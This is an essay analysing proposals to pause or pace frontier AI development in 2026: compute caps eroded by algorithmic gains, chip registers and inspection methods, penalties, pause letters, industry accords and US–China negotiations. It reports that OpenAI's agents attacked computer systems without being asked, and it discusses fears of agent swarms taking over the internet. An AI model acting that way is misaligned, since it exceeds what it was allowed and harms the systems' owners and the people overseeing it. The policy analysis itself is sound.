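A fixed limit on computing power becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after *t* years a developer who stays within the limit can do what would once have taken 3<sup>t</sup> times as much computing power, or 243 times as much after five years.

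The table starts with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about five times what GPT-4 took to train. It also shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips a developer would need to train an equally good model in 100 days, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second:

| Years after the limit takes effect | How much looser it is | Calculations for an equally good model | H100s needed |
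|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,100 |
| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 120 |

To keep the limit equally strict, regulators would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. They could write the lower limits into the rules, but enforcing them would require finding ever smaller groups of chips. The 29,000 chips at the start draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 40,000 American homes. The 120 chips at the end draw as much as 170 homes and would fit in an ordinary office building.

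The usual reply is that developers need computing power to find better algorithms, so limiting it would also slow the improvements that undermine the limit. Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions imply that algorithms would improve only 1.4-fold a year when AI spending levels off. At that rate, the limit would be 5.4 times looser after five years instead of 243 times, and an equally good model would still need about 5,400 chips.

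This reply works only if the limit covers research. A cap on the size of a single training run would let a company run thousands of experiments just below it. AI systems that do research could also find improvements with fewer experiments. Newer estimates put the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year, which would make the limit almost 7,800 times looser in five years. A fixed limit on training runs could therefore delay progress by a few years, but a lasting limit would have to restrict total research computing or the research itself.

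### How inspectors could check

Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on ideas because advanced AI needs unusual equipment. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and they depend on even fewer suppliers of chip-making machines. A government could give each chip a serial number at the factory and require its owner to report its location. Satellite images can show the cooling systems and power lines of a large data centre, and electricity companies know their biggest customers.

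Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. There are several possibilities:

- Chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of their work.
- Inspectors could repeat a small part of a training run that a company had declared, to see whether they got the same result.
- Builders could restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve users but the groups couldn't train a large model together.

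Random checks can work well at sites that inspectors know about. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and its owner secretly uses 1% of them for banned training. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random, and can tell what each one is doing, have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. But sampling at that site would not reveal a second site that the owner never declared.

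Smuggling makes undeclared sites more likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the American Senate in December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). The 29,000 H100s that could reach the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations have less than 1% of the computing power that Meta plans for its Hyperion site. A new register would also have to rely on owners to declare chips already in use.

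Anthropic thinks pausing or slowing AI development would be much harder than arms control, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", chips have many legitimate uses, and a country that secretly continued could take the lead. It also says that verifying that no violation has happened is a higher standard than detecting one. The world took decades to build the inspections and trust behind treaties such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and Anthropic doubts there will be that much time to do the same for AI.

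These difficulties affect a short pause less than a halt. In the first year, a cheater needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Five years later, about a hundred chips may be enough. Verification is therefore most practical at the beginning, which is a reason to prepare it in advance.

### Who must take part and what happens to cheats

A pause that covered only American companies would last only as long as they were willing to lose their lead. Anthropic's June conditions therefore require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to verify one another's compliance. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

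Companies in the same country may also face legal difficulties, because competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

An agreement also needs a penalty for violations. Amodei has compared outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a violation at an AI company can publish it but can't stop the training run.

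Within one country, a legislature can enforce a pause or slowdown by letting officials fine a company or close a data centre. Against another country, the mildest effective penalty is probably to stop selling it chips, which works slowly because the chips it already has will run for years. Some advocates of a halt would go much further. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many people recoil from this, but the members of any treaty need to decide what they will do about a country that ignores it.

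### Calls for restraint before 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No major developer announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched the AI company xAI four months later.

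The letter met few of the requirements for a working pause. It called for verification but didn't describe a method, and it gave no test for "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so another company couldn't have known whether its own system exceeded the limit.

In October 2025, the same institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. It would permit ordinary AI, but somebody would have to decide when a system was close enough to superintelligence to be banned.

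Under a draft treaty from November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. It would also monitor every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach that limit. Research that makes superintelligence easier to build or compliance harder to verify would be banned too.

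The ban on research is essential to the plan because, if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, a training run at the treaty's limit could already produce a better model than GPT-4. But research is the hardest part to police, since a good idea for an algorithm can fit on a page. The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, hurting investors, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse of power, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

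### The proposals of 2026

By 2026, the leaders of AI companies were making some of these arguments. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development.

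The letter was a request for the option to slow down, and people could sign it without wanting to slow down yet. Some signers wanted more than the option. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that the world must coordinate to slow "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown, whereas he had previously asked only for the option of one. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with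 authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported the 2023 letter because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

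This is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments needed the time too. They could have spent it on chip registers, inspection methods and talks with China, none of which requires a powerful model. *Pacing the Frontier* still called for such tools three years later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles. Parekh's summary shows how they would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

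- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block training as well as release.
- Evaluators would have the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

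The last of these is the closest to a pause, because a company that couldn't improve its safety would have to stop. Its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined a matching improvement, and safety has no scale comparable to the rough measures of ability, such as time horizons.

The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Limit | Who must take part | Verification | What lets development resume |
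|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | Required, no method | At least six months |
| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence | Everyone | Not specified | Scientific agreement and public support |
| Draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, plus limits on research | A coalition led by the US and China | Tracking chips and their use | Evidence that development can be safe |
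| Anthropic, June 2026 | Not specified | Leading laboratories in several countries | Required, no method | Required, not specified |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A wait, plus thresholds of ability | Frontier companies under US law | Evaluators and licensed testers | End of the wait, or better safety |

### What companies and the White House did

Anthropic is also taking its own steps, which Amodei calls experiments and not permanent commitments. Besides the 14-day wait and the training delay, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

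Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the current trend, a rival's time horizon would grow about 1.3-fold in six weeks. That would put Anthropic at a real disadvantage, but it would hardly change when the world gets a given level of AI unless others wait too.

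The White House prefers to let companies restrain themselves. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI safety, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

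*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee everything. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

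None of the accord's four layers limits how fast AI may advance, so a company could comply fully while accelerating. The accord could still help with pacing later, because independent auditors would already be familiar with the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

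### Stopping a release and stopping development

The same administration has shown it can act quickly when it wants to. On 10 June, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one.

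The episode shows that governments can act quickly enough to stop an AI product, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop AI development. Users around the world notice when a public model is withdrawn, but a training run happens inside a private building, and officials may not know that it has started. After withdrawing a model, the developer still has it and may be able to use it to help build the next one.

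Blocking a release could even speed up development. AI companies are short of chips and use many of them to serve customers. A company that can't sell its best model may have more chips free for research, though it would also have less money to buy more. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI development would have to control training and internal use, as Amodei's November proposal would.

### Whether stopping is "infeasible and undesirable"

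Amodei wants to slow AI down but writes that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

The first reason is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a verified pause that includes the other states. The second means that advocates of a pause have to accept that some patients would die who might have lived if AI had produced a cure a year sooner. But a cure that comes a year late still saves those who fall ill afterwards, whereas nobody could undo a loss of control. The third reason matters most, and people who want a halt reject it.

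Critics of pacing argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so pacing would only delay the same disaster. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

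Amodei's position is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June article, which supported giving the world the option of a temporary pause. Perhaps he means only that pausing now, without verification, would be a mistake. If so, he should consider a pause more feasible as verification improves, and he and the supporters of a pause should want the same verification tools.

Other critics doubt his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. He adds in his newsletter that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Scientific American reports similar suspicions about Anthropic's June proposal, which came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. To sceptics, such warnings can be a way to attract regulation of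 frontier AI while Anthropic keeps racing to develop it.

Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In October, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it proved in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Amodei's November proposal is stricter. It would let testers block training, let states go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

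*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own rules, often to keep out competitors. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would cost Anthropic more than a small start-up. They could still protect the leaders from a newcomer that was about to catch up but couldn't afford the same safety staff.

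Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay. The rise is hard to interpret because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, though some people may see it as proof that the delay was not a real sacrifice. Motives also matter less for a law than for a promise, because a limit that inspectors can check and officials can enforce works even if the person who proposed it hoped to profit.

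### The United States and China

The largest gap in every proposal from 2026 is China. None of the six companies in the White House accord is Chinese, and a law passed by Congress couldn't place evaluators in Chinese laboratories. The two governments have begun talking, however, and during a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit AI development or require either country to let the other inspect its data centres.

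Amodei wants to coordinate with China while continuing to restrict its supply of chips. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead. A year-long pause could use up all of it if Chinese developers kept working at full speed.

China may be unable to develop AI at full speed, because it has much less computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate the Chinese site is about 27 months behind. China has plenty of electricity, but it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more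 energy for the same work.

The comparison covers two sites, not two countries, and Chinese models are much less than 27 months behind. Chinese developers can learn from published research and use their chips more efficiently. But matching American training runs through computing power alone would take them years. The gap therefore gives American companies some room to slow down without losing the lead.

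It also makes an agreement harder to design. If both countries froze their computing power, America's advantage would become permanent, and China would have little reason to accept. An equal cap on the size of training runs would be fairer to China, since it would restrict American companies first, but Congress might reject it for the same reason. A compromise might let China catch up to a common limit in exchange for inspections, but the United States would have to relax its export controls to allow this.

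Export controls also weaken one means of verification, a register of Nvidia chips. The register is useful only if developers depend on Nvidia, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to switch. TechNode (2026) reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Inspectors would therefore need access to Huawei's factories as well, which only the Chinese government can grant.

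People also disagree about who should negotiate. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to starting with democracies, because the risks extend beyond them. It recommends a United Nations process that would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems and would design verification for rivals who distrust each other. This would include more countries and have more legitimacy, but it would probably take longer. For a short pause, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the developers that matter. A lasting halt would eventually need almost every country, because better algorithms would put dangerous training runs within reach of smaller ones.

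American policy may change before any such talks produce results. According to the second part of *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and pressure for restrictions is growing. Congress could give officials power to inspect and block training runs in the United States, where most leading developers are. That would be enough to control how fast American companies develop AI, and it would give American negotiators a working inspection system to offer China.
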